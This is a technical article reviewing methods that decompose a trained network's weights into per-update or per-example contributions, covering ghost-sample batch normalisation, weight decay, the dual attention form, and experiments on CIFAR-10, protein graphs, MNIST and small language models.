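*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) adapts that formula but treats momentum differently. It computes a separate contribution for each training sequence in the current batch and combines all older gradients into a single term. Both versions are exact, but they can assign different amounts to the same text because only the original formula tracks the text's gradient into later steps.

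### Batch normalisation and ghost samples

Single-class mini-batches clash with *batch normalisation*, a component of many image networks. For each neuron, it takes the values x₁, …, xₘ that the neuron produces for the m examples in the mini-batch, subtracts their mean μ, and divides by their standard deviation σ:

x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / σ

The network then applies a learned scale and shift. When the finished network handles a single input, there is no mini-batch, so it uses running averages of the mean and variance from training.

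Suppose a neuron outputs 5 for every truck and 1 for everything else. In a mixed mini-batch with 10 percent trucks, the mean is 1.4 and the standard deviation is 1.2, so normalisation gives 3.0 for trucks and −0.33 for the rest. The next layer can easily tell them apart. In an all-truck mini-batch, the mean is 5 and every truck comes out at zero, so normalisation has removed what the trucks have in common. The running averages are also wrong, because an average of single-class variances leaves out the differences between classes. The layers above would therefore receive different inputs in use than in training.

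Milder grouping than this also lowers accuracy. Ioffe (2017), in *Batch Renormalization*, trained a network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With ordinary mini-batches of 32, it reached 78.3 percent accuracy on held-out images. When Ioffe built each mini-batch from 16 randomly drawn classes, with two images of each, accuracy fell to 67 percent. Even on the training images it was only 72.8 percent, below the ordinary network's accuracy on held-out images. Accuracy improved when the test images also came in pairs from the same class and were normalised by their own mini-batch, so the network had evidently learned to rely on the make-up of its mini-batches.

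*Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019) comes closer to the single-class case, using mini-batches of 128 images drawn from four of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. With this setup, changing the normalisation halved the error rate in many cases.

To correct this, Pfahler and Morik add *ghost samples*, which are extra training examples that count towards the mean and variance but not towards the loss. (Ghost batch normalisation, one of the techniques in the 2019 comparison, is a different method that splits a mini-batch into smaller groups and normalises each separately.) In the truck example, adding nine ghost samples of other classes for every truck would restore the ordinary mini-batch's mixture of classes, and the value for trucks would again be 3.0.

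If there are n ghost samples for every example that counts towards the loss, the combined statistics are

μ = (μ_B + n μ_G) / (n + 1)

σ² = (σ_B² + n σ_G²) / (n + 1) + n (μ_B − μ_G)² / (n + 1)²

where B stands for the single-class examples and G for the ghosts. The last term is the variance due to the gap between the two groups. With n = 9 and means of 5 and 1, it comes to 9 × 16 / 100 = 1.44, which is the whole variance in the truck example. Anyone who programs this step from Pfahler and Morik's printed algorithm should correct two slips: the mean has the wrong sign, and the variance of the mini-batch lacks its weight of 1/(n + 1).

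Ghost samples have no loss, but they can still affect the update. The loss on a truck depends on μ and σ, which depend on the ghosts' values, which depend on the weights. If back-propagation includes this dependence, the update contains outer products built from the ghosts' inputs, and some of what the method attributes to trucks comes from pictures of other things. Treating the ghosts' values as constants prevents this.

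Ioffe warns against normalising with the running averages during training, although this would be simpler and would avoid any dependence on the mini-batch. Gradient steps then keep changing the weights in ways that the normalisation cancels, and the weights can grow without limit while the loss stays the same. Ioffe also mentions an earlier proposal to compute the statistics from a separate, fixed mini-batch, which adds computation to training and doesn't guarantee normalised values for examples outside that mini-batch. Ghost samples also add computation, because each one has to pass through the network.

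### Ridge plots

Single-class training yields thousands of scores for each input and layer, and Pfahler and Morik summarise them in a *ridge plot*: a stack of curves, one per class, on a common horizontal axis. The axis is the cosine score. Each curve is a smoothed histogram, made by placing a small bump at the score of every update from that class and adding up the bumps. (Statisticians call this kernel density estimation, and the width of the bumps the bandwidth.)

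The bumps are not all equally high. Pfahler and Morik weight each update by the length of its contribution, ‖Δₜf‖. Otherwise a thousand updates that barely moved the pre-activation would drown out ten that largely determined it. The weighting also puts back the information that the cosine discards. Length times cosine is γₜ / ‖Wf‖, so a class's weighted average cosine is

(sum of γₜ over the class) / (‖Wf‖ × sum of ‖Δₜf‖ over the class)

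The numerator is the class's total dot-product score. The denominator is the score the class would have if all its contributions pointed in the same direction as the pre-activation, which is the largest possible value. A ridge far to the right therefore shows that a class's updates consistently pushed towards the final pre-activation, while a wide ridge centred on zero shows that they pushed both towards and away from it and mostly cancelled out.

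If a plotting program scales every ridge to the same area, a ridge's position shows how consistent the class was, but its height does not show how much the class contributed, so the total dot-product score has to be reported beside it. Pfahler and Morik use a bandwidth of 0.1, which is large compared with the differences one would expect in a wide layer. If most cosines lie within 0.05 of zero, this bandwidth merges them into a single peak and may hide a small but steady difference between two classes. The starting weights belong to no class and have no ridge, so the plot omits their contribution, as does the formula.

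### Weight decay allows more than one exact sum

The choice of how to count weight decay changes the scores. Let d be the fraction of the weights that decay removes at each step, and Uₜ the part of the step that comes from gradients. Then

Wₜ = (1 − d) Wₜ₋₁ + Uₜ

In AdamW, d is the learning rate times the weight-decay setting. In this notation, Δₜ = Uₜ − dWₜ₋₁. One way to separate the two parts is to enter the decay as an update of its own:

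W = W₀ + (U₁ + … + Uₙ) − d(W₀ + W₁ + … + Wₙ₋₁)

Eichin and colleagues do this with a formula that covers a whole network. For one layer with a fixed input, it reduces to the line above, with a gradient term and a decay term at every step.

The other way is to let decay shrink everything that came before it:

W = (1 − d)ⁿ W₀ + (1 − d)ⁿ⁻¹ U₁ + … + (1 − d) Uₙ₋₁ + Uₙ

This leaves no decay terms, only older updates that have shrunk. At d = 0.001, an update keeps 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, of its size after 1,000 steps, and less than 1 percent after 5,000. Wang and Aitchison likewise describe AdamW's weights as a moving average of past updates with a *timescale* of 1/d steps. The decay is often slower than in this example. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, give 0.1 as the typical weight-decay setting for language models. With a learning rate of 0.0006, d is then 0.00006,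 so an update takes about 17,000 steps to shrink to 37 percent of its size.

For example, suppose a layer starts at zero, a single update contributes (2, 0), and 1,000 steps of decay alone follow at d = 0.001. The pre-activation ends at (0.74, 0), with a squared length of 0.54.

| Sum | Update's dot-product score | Total score of the decay terms | Update's cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay as separate updates | 1.47 | −0.93 | 1 |
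| Decay as shrinkage | 0.54 | none | 1 |

Both rows add up to 0.54. In the first, the update contributed nearly three times the final total and decay removed most of it, while in the second the update contributed exactly the total. The cosine score is 1 in both rows because shrinking a vector doesn't change its direction. This holds in general for the gradient part Uₜ, and is a point in favour of the cosine.

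The cosine loses this advantage if the decay stays mixed into each update. Late in training, Wₜ₋₁ is close to W, so the decay part of a step contributes roughly −d times the pre-activation, and its cosine with the pre-activation is near −1. Mixing it in lowers the score of every late update, whatever examples the update used, and the effect is strongest where the gradient part is small.

The choice of how to treat weight decay matters most for the starting weights. Treating decay as separate updates leaves their full contribution, W₀f, in the sum, and the decay terms gradually remove it. Treating decay as shrinkage reduces their contribution to (1 − d)ⁿW₀f. After 10,000 steps at d = 0.001, this is less than a ten-thousandth of W₀f, so Pfahler and Morik's omission of W₀ would hardly matter.

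We can't decide between the two by algebra, but the shrinkage version has some predictive success. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) measured the loss of finished language models, with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters, on each training batch in the order training had used them. A lower loss means that the model retained more of that batch. They compared these losses with each update's coefficient in the final weights, which is its learning rate multiplied by all the later shrinkage factors. When the learning rate repeatedly fell to zero and rose again, the loss was lowest for batches with large coefficients and returned to its baseline where the coefficient was zero.

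Early in training, however, the two did not match, and batches with large coefficients had little lasting effect. To predict the curve, the researchers had to multiply a power of the coefficient by a power of the fraction of training completed, which lowers the early values. They attribute this to the loss surface shifting during training, so that an old update may survive in the weights but no longer help with its own batch. The size of an update's surviving contribution is therefore, by itself, a poor measure of how much the model still benefits from having trained on that batch.

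Irie and colleagues point out that one can often rewrite a trained matrix as a shorter list of outer products. This list would need less storage and give the same pre-activations, but its terms would no longer correspond to anything that happened in training.

### Which layers the method covers

Pfahler and Morik state their method for linear maps without a bias, in feed-forward and convolutional networks. One can include a bias as an extra column of W. A convolutional layer applies one small matrix to every patch of an image, so each update contributes at every position. One can score a single position, or concatenate all positions into one vector and score that. The dot-product score of the concatenated vector is the sum of the scores at each position.

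The 2021 paper does not cover transformers, but its algebra needs only a matrix that multiplies a vector, and transformers have many of these. In each attention layer, three matrices turn a token's vector into a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine how much each token draws on the others, and values are what it draws. A fourth matrix multiplies the result, and the feed-forward layers have their own matrices. Irie and colleagues note that the split applies to any linear layer trained by gradient descent, and give the query, key and value maps as an example. For each of these matrices, one token's vector takes the place of f, and the sum and both scores stay the same.

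The steps between the matrices need separate treatment. A transformer scores a pair of tokens by the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. Both vectors are sums over updates, so their dot product is a sum over pairs of updates, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix. With n training steps there are (n + 1)² such pairs, counting the starting weights as an update. A softmax then turns the scores into proportions, and the split has to stop there, as it does at a ReLU. If the proportions are held fixed at their final values, the attention layer's output is again linear in the value vectors and can be split by the updates to the value matrix. This split shows which updates supplied the information a token received, but not which ones led it to attend to the tokens that information came from.

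## What the 2021 method showed in an image network and a graph network

Pfahler and Morik tried their method on two classifiers, one for small photographs and one for graphs of proteins. In both, updates from all classes contributed in much the same way to the early layers, and updates from the input's class contributed more only in later layers. They also retrained the graph network with fewer layers to test a conclusion drawn from the plots.

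### Classes separate with depth

The image experiment used CIFAR-10 and VGG-16, a standard network with 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Each mini-batch had 128 photographs. Of these, 88 came from a single class and counted towards the loss, and 40 were ghost samples, four from each class, for batch normalisation. When the single class is trucks, giving all 128 photographs equal weight in the normalisation would make the trucks' share 72 percent. The version in Pfahler's dissertation gives the 88 trucks the combined weight of one ghost sample, which cuts the trucks' share to 12 percent.

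Training used plain stochastic gradient descent for 35 epochs, so momentum didn't mix the classes' updates. The network reached 82 percent accuracy on test images (the dissertation gives 80 percent for the same set-up). Pfahler notes that the training loss fell more slowly with single-class mini-batches than with ordinary ones. A slimmer VGG-16 later reached 92 percent with ordinary mini-batches, but it also trained for 200 epochs on randomly cropped and rotated images, so it's unclear how much the single-class mini-batches lowered accuracy.

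For a photograph of a truck, the ridge plot at layer 4 looked similar for all ten classes. At layer 10, car and truck updates both had a strong influence. By layer 13, the truck ridge had a clear peak at high cosines. Planes and birds influenced each other's middle layers, as cars and trucks did.

A likely reason is that a training image affects a new one only as far as their inputs to the layer match. Most photographs contain similar edges and patches of colour, so their inputs to an early layer can match even when their classes differ. Deeper in the network, the inputs match mainly when both images show the same kind of thing, or related kinds such as cars and trucks. This fits earlier findings, which Pfahler cites, that early convolutional filters respond to edges and textures and later ones to patterns typical of a class. But one could probably find much the same pattern by comparing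 the trained network's representations of the images, without recording any updates.

### The top-ranked images

Pfahler and Morik also displayed the training images with the highest scores. For the truck, most of these were other trucks, with some cars at layer 10. The trucks at layer 13 looked very much alike, while those at layer 4 were shown from various angles. The dissertation describes the same contrast but swaps the labels on the two sets of images, so it is unclear which set belongs to which layer. These are also only a few examples, judged by eye.

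A bigger problem with ranking single images in this experiment is that, as Pfahler explains, every image in a mini-batch gets an equal share of the credit for the batch's update. Two trucks can therefore differ in score simply because they were in different mini-batches. If each image's own effect stayed the same in every epoch and the mini-batches were reshuffled each time, the differences due to the 87 other images in its mini-batch would still be about 1.6 times as large after 35 epochs as those due to the image itself. The ratio would be about three if the first ten epochs dominated the scores. The ranking could easily pick out trucks as a class, but it would be bad at identifying which trucks mattered. Later controlled tests also showed limits to scoring whole batches.

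### Why early updates dominated one layer

At layer 14, the first fully connected layer, the top-ranked images came from many classes. Pfahler and Morik traced them to updates from very early in training, when the network was still changing in large steps.

The dot-product score favours such updates because it rises with a contribution's length. In this experiment, the learning rate started at 0.01 and fell tenfold every ten epochs, so the same gradient would produce a step 100 times as large in epoch 5 as in epoch 25. The earlier contribution would score higher if its cosine with the pre-activation were above 0.01, even if the later one pointed exactly along the pre-activation. The first ten epochs account for 90 percent of the sum of the learning rates for the run. Early gradients also tend to be large because the network is still making big errors.

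The high scores of these early updates may reflect a response common to all photographs rather than anything specific to trucks. One could check this by comparing the top-ranked images for inputs from several classes.

Ranking by cosine would remove the advantage that larger updates have, but then an update too small to matter could rank first. Ridge plots are less sensitive to a few extreme updates because each ridge combines about 1,170 updates. In one ridge plot for a photograph of a frog, updates from frog images had the most influence at layer 14, the same layer where the truck's top-ranked images were mixed.

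The dissertation, however, places the mixed images in the first layer instead of the 14th. They would not be an anomaly there, since early layers generally do little to separate the classes. The effect of update size applies in either layer.

### Ordinary mini-batches and a comparison with TracIn

The method changes the training it is meant to explain, which is its biggest practical drawback. Pfahler later avoided this for plain gradient descent by recording a separate outer product for each image, so that mini-batches could contain any mixture of classes. In the slimmer network, which was trained this way and reached 92 percent accuracy, the early layers again had mixed influences and the later layers had class-specific ones, so the pattern doesn't depend on single-class mini-batches.

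In the later layers of this network, cars and trucks were at opposite ends of the cosine scale. Pfahler thinks this is because these layers had to learn to tell the two apart. That makes sense, because a car that the network mistakes for a truck produces an error signal that pushes against "truck", and its input closely matches that of a real truck. A related class can therefore have a large influence in either direction. Pfahler concedes that crediting updates to classes is pointless when there are only two, since any update that helps the network recognise one also helps it recognise the other.

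The 2021 paper does not compare the method with any other, but the dissertation compares it with TracIn on a photograph of a ship, using the last layer and one checkpoint from each of the 200 epochs. The two methods had none of their top seven images in common. TracIn's images looked alike, while the tracked updates gave a more varied set of ships. Pfahler says this is typical, and that the tracking method often finds images that are easy to mistake for another class, or even mislabelled ones, such as a picture of two women labelled "truck".

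Pfahler argues that TracIn finds similar images, whereas tracking finds the ones that contributed most to the representation. The comparison can't confirm this, because nobody knows which images mattered for the ship. One way to find out is to remove the top-ranked images and retrain, as Tsai and colleagues did for their scores, but neither the paper nor the dissertation includes this test.

### One graph layer instead of five

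The second experiment used ogbg-ppa, a dataset in which each graph is a network of associated proteins from one species. *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020) introduces the dataset and explains its construction. The researchers chose 100 proteins at random from each of 1,581 species. For each chosen protein, they took all proteins within two links, removed the chosen protein, and thinned out the rest to fewer than 300. Seven numbers on each link give the approximate confidence in different types of association, such as whether two genes are active together. The task is to predict which of 37 broad groups, such as mammals or a family of bacteria, the species belongs to. The test graphs come from species that are not in the training data.

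Pfahler and Morik used a graph neural network with five graph layers and vectors of 300 numbers. In each graph layer, every protein's vector is recomputed from those of its neighbours:

new vector for v = MLP( sum over neighbours u of ReLU(xᵤ + W φᵤᵥ) )

Here xᵤ is the neighbour's current vector, φᵤᵥ holds the seven numbers on the link, and MLP is a small network of fully connected layers. The method can split Wφᵤᵥ and each linear map inside the MLP. The network trained on single-class mini-batches of 32 graphs and reached 71.5 percent accuracy on the test graphs, similar to the accuracy of the benchmark's standard models.

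For the graph network, Pfahler and Morik relied on ridge plots, because pictures of graphs with more than 100 proteins mean little to most viewers. Only the last two linear maps, the output layer and the one before it, responded mainly to updates from the correct class. In all the earlier maps, the classes looked almost the same. Pfahler and Morik concluded that the network gained little from its depth, and trained another with a single graph layer, which reached 71 percent.

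This is the paper's strongest evidence, because it is the only result that could have disproved the reading of the plots. If the four extra graph layers had contributed much, removing them should have lowered the accuracy substantially. The half-point difference is small even compared with chance variation. *Open Graph Benchmark* reports a standard deviation of about one point between runs on validation data for similar five-layer networks.

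The test supports the conclusion about depth more than it supports the method. VGG-16's early layers also hardly separated the classes, but Pfahler and Morik took this as a normal sign of layers that detect edges and textures. Such a plot can therefore come from a layer that does useful general work or from one the network doesn't need, and retraining was necessary to tell which. A fuller test would also shorten a network whose plots are class-specific at every layer and check whether its accuracy falls.

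Momentum would also blur the differences between the ridges. The graph network was trained with a momentum of 0.9, so most of each update came from earlier mini-batches, usually of other classes. This can't be the whole explanation, since the last two maps were trained the same way and still separated the classes, but it could have hidden weaker differences in the earlier maps.

Test accuracy may also not reflect everything the extra layers learned. *Open Graph Benchmark* reports a gap of almost 30 points between training and test accuracy for its best standard model. When the researchers split the graphs at random instead of by species, the same model reached 92.9 percent on the test graphs, more than 20 points higher. Much of the difficulty is therefore in generalizing to new species, and extra layers could improve the fit to the training species without helping on new ones.

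Other networks can exceed 71 percent on this dataset. *Can Classic GNNs Be Strong Baselines for Graph-level Tasks?* (2025) reports that an improved version of another graph network raised accuracy by about 9 percent and took first place on the benchmark's leaderboard. The one-layer result applies to the network tested here and its training, and doesn't show that one graph layer is enough for protein graphs in general.

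### What it costs to keep every update

Pfahler and Morik stored every update in full, without compression.

| | Image network | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one update | 129 MB | 7.1 MB |
| Number of updates | 11,685 | 278,500 |
| Disk space | 1.5 TB | 1.9 TB |
| Extra training time | 453% | 54% |
| Time for one explanation | 10 minutes | 66 minutes |

The disk space needed is the size of an update times the number of updates, so a small network that trains for many steps can need more than a large one. Tracking slowed training more for the image network because it had to write 129 MB to disk at every step. Its epochs took 72 seconds each, compared with about 13 without tracking. The program has to load the whole record of updates from disk to explain even a single input. The graph network's record was only about a quarter larger than the image network's but took more than six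 times as long to process, so the number of updates seems to matter as well as their total size. Explaining several inputs together saves time because they can share one pass through the record.

Pfahler and Morik suggest storing low-rank factors instead of full matrices. The standard VGG-16 has a fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs. At four bytes per number, a full update to it takes 67 MB. With plain gradient descent, the update is a sum of at most 88 outer products, one for each photograph that counts towards the loss. Storing each product takes only an error signal and an input, or 8,192 numbers, so the whole update takes at most 2.9 MB, about 23 times less. Over 11,685 updates, this layer's record would shrink from 784 GB to 34 GB, with no loss of accuracy beyond rounding. That would save about half of the 1.5 TB.

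In the graph network, storing updates as factors would take more space than storing them directly. Its graphs contain 243 proteins on average, according to *Repurposing Unified Topological Signatures for Graph Representation Learning* (2026), so a mini-batch of 32 graphs sends almost 7,800 vectors through a layer. For a 300-by-300 matrix, two factors for each vector would take about 50 times as much space as the update. Convolutional layers have a similar problem because they apply one small matrix at many positions in every image. Pfahler's later software stores each layer's updates in whichever form is smaller.

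That software made it practical to record each image's contribution separately. For the slimmer VGG-16, with 78,000 updates, storing a contribution for every image in each mini-batch of 128 took 11 TB, compared with 6 TB for whole-batch updates. Training took 5.6 times as long as without tracking, compared with 3.6 times for whole batches. Pfahler then added up each image's contributions over all 200 epochs, leaving one set of weight changes for each of the 50,000 training images. These sums make explanations faster and still give each image's total dot-product score, but they no longer show when in training an image had its effect.

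## The same sum as attention over training examples, 2022

Pfahler and Morik split a layer's pre-activation by training update, and an update usually mixes many examples. In 2022, Irie and colleagues split the same sum of updates by individual training input and described the result as a form of the attention used in transformers. This arrangement makes it clearer what the dot-product score measures, and it led them to claim that a trained network forgets nothing.

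### A trained layer as a list of keys and values

Attention compares a query with a list of stored items, each of which has a key and a value. The dot product of the query q with an item's key k is that item's *attention weight*, and the output is the sum of the values multiplied by their weights:

output = (k₁·q)v₁ + (k₂·q)v₂ + … + (k_T·q)v_T

A linear layer trained by plain gradient descent computes a sum of this kind. Each training input x adds the outer product exᵀ to the weights, where e is its error signal. Multiplying that product by a new input f gives

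(exᵀ)f = e(xᵀf) = (x·f)e

because xᵀf is a single number. If T inputs passed through the layer in training, the pre-activation is therefore

Wf = W₀f + (x₁·f)e₁ + … + (x_T·f)e_T

The training inputs are the keys, their error signals are the values, and the test input is the query. Irie and colleagues call this attention computation the *dual form* of the layer, and the ordinary multiplication by W its *primal form*. The two forms give the same output for every input.

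Irie and colleagues stress that none of this mathematics is new. In *Theoretical foundation of potential functions method in pattern recognition* (1964), Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoèr proved that the perceptron is a special case of their own method, which classifies a new input by adding up a function of its relation to each training input. When a perceptron misclassifies a training input, its learning rule adds that input to the weights or subtracts it. The final weights are a sum of training inputs with plus and minus signs, and the output for a new input is the sum of its dot products with those training inputs, with the same signs. Textbooks usually present this result for a single output. Irie and colleagues applied it to whole matrices inside deep networks, and knew of no earlier work that had studied deep networks this way.

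A transformer passes its attention weights through a softmax, so they are positive and add up to 1, whereas the weights in this sum can be negative and have any total. If a test input is perpendicular to every training input, all the weights are zero and the layer's output is W₀f, as if the layer had never been trained. Shuffling the list leaves the output unchanged, although the vectors in it depend on when training produced them, since the layers below keep changing.

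The equivalence also works in reverse. Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, use it to study how a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. They prove that the output of a softmax attention layer equals the prediction of a second, imaginary model after one step of gradient descent on the prompt. They call this second model "dual", but note that the word doesn't have its usual meaning from optimisation theory. The theorem describes what a trained model does with a prompt, not how training produced the model.

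### What the dot-product score multiplies

An attention weight measures only how well a stored input matches the new one. The dot-product score of Pfahler and Morik compares the whole contribution with the pre-activation. For a single training example the contribution is (x·f)e, so

γ = ((x·f)e)·(Wf) = (x·f) × (e·Wf)

The score is the input match multiplied by the agreement between the error signal and the pre-activation. In the earlier three-update example, the test input was (1, 2) and the pre-activation was (1.1, 2.2). The table gives training inputs and error signals that would produce the contributions of those three updates.

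| Update | Training input | Error signal | Input match | Agreement | Dot-product score | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.32 |
| 3 | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.89 |

All three training inputs match the test input equally well, so ranking them by attention weight can't separate them. Their dot-product scores differ because their error signals differ.

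The cosine score, by contrast, may not reflect how similar the training input is to the test input. Dividing by the length of the contribution cancels the size of the input match and leaves only its sign, so the cosine score of a single example is the cosine between e and Wf, with its sign reversed if the match is negative. If the layer's inputs come out of a ReLU, no match can be negative, so the match doesn't affect the score and an example that barely overlaps with the test image can rank first. The problem is milder for a mini-batch, because the matches still determine how much each example's error signal counts in the batch's total contribution.

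TracIn's score for one layer also includes the input match, but multiplies it by the agreement between two gradients. TracIn therefore measures whether the training example lowered the test example's loss, while the dot-product score measures whether the training example pushed the layer towards the vector it now computes.

### Which digits get the attention

Irie and colleagues based their experiments on the attention weights alone. They trained a small network on MNIST handwritten digits with plain stochastic gradient descent. The network had two hidden layers of 800 ReLU units, and therefore three weight matrices. It reached 97 percent accuracy on test images after 3,000 steps with mini-batches of 128. This training gives each matrix 384,000 slots in its dual form. Storing every key and value for all three matrices would take about 1.5 billion numbers, some 1,200 times as many as the network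 has weights.

For a test image of a 6, training images of 6s had high weights in every layer, but some 0s scored as high or higher. One picture of a 0 kept appearing among the top three matches in different experiments. Irie and colleagues presume that it overlaps with many other images. A dot product doesn't correct for size, so an image with a lot of ink tends to score high against many others.

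Because the top few matches could be misleading, they also added up the attention weights for each class and checked whether the network had predicted the class with the highest total.

| Layer | Correct predictions: top class is the network's answer | Wrong predictions: top class is the network's answer | Wrong predictions: top class is the true digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 75.1% | 49.5% | 17.2% |
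| Middle | 78.8% | 52.9% | 18.0% |
| Last | 84.7% | 60.1% | 20.6% |

Guessing would give 10 percent. In the columns for wrong predictions, the totals matched the network's mistaken answer about three times as often as they matched the true digit, so they reflect something about the network and not only the right answer. With 97 percent accuracy, though, each run had only about 300 wrong predictions to test this on.

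The totals may not reveal anything about training. At the input layer the keys are the raw images, so one could compute the totals without training a network. In the later layers no weight is negative, and the total for a class is the dot product of the test input with the sum of that class's stored inputs, which amounts to comparing the test image with an average representation of each class. One might get similar percentages by computing those averages in the finished network, with no record of training.

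The full dual form would reproduce the network's answer every time. Attention weights alone fail to match that answer in 15 percent of correct predictions, even at the last layer, because they leave out the starting weights and the error signals. Late in training, the network already classifies most digits with near certainty, so most error signals are close to zero. A training image seen then can have a large attention weight but contribute almost nothing.

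Irie and colleagues tried to correct for this by multiplying each weight by the length of its error signal, but found no consistent trend. They suspect this is because the length disregards the signs of the error signal's entries, so an example that pushed hard towards "6" counts the same as one that pushed equally hard against it. Judging by the factored score, e·Wf would be a better multiplier because it takes the signs into account. Irie and colleagues point out that the usual heatmaps of attention in transformers ignore the values too.

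The 500 highest-scoring examples were spread noisily across training, with no clear sign that recent examples mattered more. But this result covers only how well the inputs matched. Early examples could still have contributed more because the network made larger errors then. The run also lasted little more than six epochs.

The learning rate is also part of the error signal, and it can strongly affect which examples count. Bergsma and colleagues cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak after 70 percent of a language model's training. The finished model had its lowest loss on batches from shortly before the cut, not on the most recent ones. They then trained ten models with 610 million parameters, placing the same code-rich text in a different tenth of training each time. The model with the best final performance on such text had seen it at the point in training where loss was lowest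 in the first test. The researchers couldn't have found this from attention weights, because changing the learning rate doesn't alter the input match.

### Digits and clothes

The next experiment added Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Irie and colleagues trained one network on both datasets together for 5,000 steps. Both datasets used the same ten outputs, so the digit 9 and the ankle boot shared an output. Accuracy was 97 percent on digits and 87 percent on clothes.

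For a test image of an ankle boot, the best matches at the input layer were mostly other ankle boots. In the later layers the weight spread over both datasets, and the top three matches at the last layer included digits, one of them a 9. A 5 was also among the top matches for a sandal, which shares its output with the digit 5. This makes sense, since the last layer has to send boots and 9s to the same output through one matrix, which is easier if their representations are alike. But the evidence is only a few pictures, and a dress had no digits among its top matches. For the sandal, the class with the highest total wasn't the one the network correctly chose.

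They then trained a network for 3,000 steps on digits, followed by 3,000 on clothes. Its accuracy reached 85 percent on clothes but fell from 97 to 45 percent on digits. This loss of an earlier skill when a network learns a new one is called *catastrophic forgetting*.

The attention weights plausibly explain one such error, where the network classified a clear 1 as a 3. Label 3 in Fashion-MNIST is the dress, which is a narrow upright shape like a 1. At the input layer, the 1s and the dresses both had high weights. Deeper in the network, the weight spread further across the two datasets, and by the last layer the dresses had the highest total weight. The network seems to have treated the 1 partly as a dress, and the dresses' error signals pushed its output towards 3.

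### Matching passages in small language models

Irie and colleagues also trained two small language models, each with a single LSTM layer. An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads a text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. One model learned *Aesop's Fables* character by character, and the other learned about two million words of Wikipedia. For the last token of a test passage, they added up each training token's attention weights in the LSTM's main matrix over every time training used that token, then looked for the tokens with the highest totals.

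The Wikipedia results looked sensible. For a sentence about a warship that began "Her principal role", the top three training passages were similarly structured ones from articles on other warships, such as "Her main battery guns". A similarly structured sentence about the singer Nina Simone, "Her first hit song", wasn't among the top matches. In the fables, a passage about a wolf running off "as fast as his legs would carry him" matched others about doing something fast.

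These examples show that the match depends on the subject as well as the grammar, but not that the warship passages taught the model how to continue the sentence. Irie and colleagues found the comparison with the singer by hand, and they didn't measure how often the matches were this good. The method shows which training passages the layer combined, but not how the combination produces a sensible next word.

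Larger models would need far more storage. The paper estimates that the keys for one self-attention layer of the largest GPT-3 model, which trained on 300 billion tokens, would take 14 petabytes. If training is exactly reproducible, researchers can avoid storing the keys by training the model once, computing the queries, then repeating the training and computing the attention weights as each key appears. They keep only the totals and the top matches. This doubles the computation needed for training. The method also doesn't work on a finished model whose training inputs are lost.

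### Does a network forget nothing?

Irie and colleagues write that "nothing is forgotten" in the dual form. It keeps every key and value from training, so the only limit on what the layer can remember is how well it retrieves them. Their example is the network that lost its ability to classify digits after training on clothing. If the attention weights on all the clothing examples were set to zero, the network would classify digits as well as it did before it was trained on clothing.

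Because the final weights are the initial weights plus every update, removing the last 3,000 updates from every matrix leaves exactly the weights the network had after 3,000 steps, when it scored 97 percent. Saving a copy of the weights at that step would give the same result. In both cases the information comes from a record kept during training, not from the final weights.

The final weights hold much less information than the list of vector pairs that produced them. The last matrix has 8,000 weights, but 384,000 pairs went into it during the first experiment, each pair containing 810 numbers. Many different lists of pairs would add up to the same matrix, so nobody could recover the original list from it. Irie and colleagues describe training as "lossy compression" in the paper's introduction. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats a trained layer as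 a memory that links each input to its error, and training as compressing those links into the weights.

A lost memory may still be retrievable, depending on how later updates cancelled it. Suppose one training example adds an update with input (1, 1) and error signal (1, 0), and a later one adds an update with input (1, 0) and error signal (−1, 0). For the test input (1, 0), the contributions are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which cancel. For the test input (0, 1), they are (1, 0) and (0, 0), so the first example's effect is intact. This can be called a failure of retrieval, since a different test input still brings the memory back. But if the later example's input had also been (1, 1), the two updates would cancel for every test input. The list would still contain both pairs, but the trained matrix would be the same as if neither had existed.

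Forgetting therefore depends on how much the old and new inputs overlap at each layer. If the vectors for clothing were perpendicular to the vectors for digits at every layer, learning about clothing would leave the outputs for digits unchanged. ReLU layers make this unlikely because their outputs are never negative, and two vectors without negative entries are perpendicular only if no unit is active in both.

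Other optimisers change the terms in the sum. Momentum keeps every outer product but changes its size. Behrouz and colleagues describe it as a second memory, which stores recent gradients and feeds them to the weights. With a constant learning rate and the usual momentum coefficient of 0.9, examples in the last step count only a tenth as much as earlier ones, because training stops before the rest of their effect arrives. Weight decay shrinks the contribution of older examples. Wang and Aitchison express AdamW's timescale in epochs to show how much of the dataset still contributes to the current weights.

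Language models also forget in practice, even if the updates from early batches survive in the sum. Bergsma and colleagues found that finished models do about as well on batches from early in training as on text they have never seen.

### Silent memories

Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) apply the claim to human memory in *Key-value memory in the brain*. They argue that people forget mainly because they can't retrieve memories, not because the brain has erased them. They cite lost memories that return with the right cue, and experiments in which researchers restored an animal's memory after amnesia by stimulating the cells involved. They propose that the hippocampus holds keys and the neocortex holds values. They call the connection with artificial networks speculative.

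To illustrate this, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 units and four outputs, one for each class, first to tell 0s from 1s and then to tell T-shirts from trousers. Its accuracy on the digits fell from about 99 percent after the first task to about 9 percent after the second. They then multiplied the keys of all the digit examples by a factor β. As β rose above 1, the network could classify digits again without retraining.

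In terms of weights, this replaces each matrix by

W₀ + β(W_A − W₀) + (W_B − W_A)

where W_A is the matrix after the digits and W_B the matrix after the clothes. The experiment therefore needs only three saved copies of the weights, not a list of keys and values. As with masking, the record supplies what the final matrix lacks, namely which part of it came from the digits.

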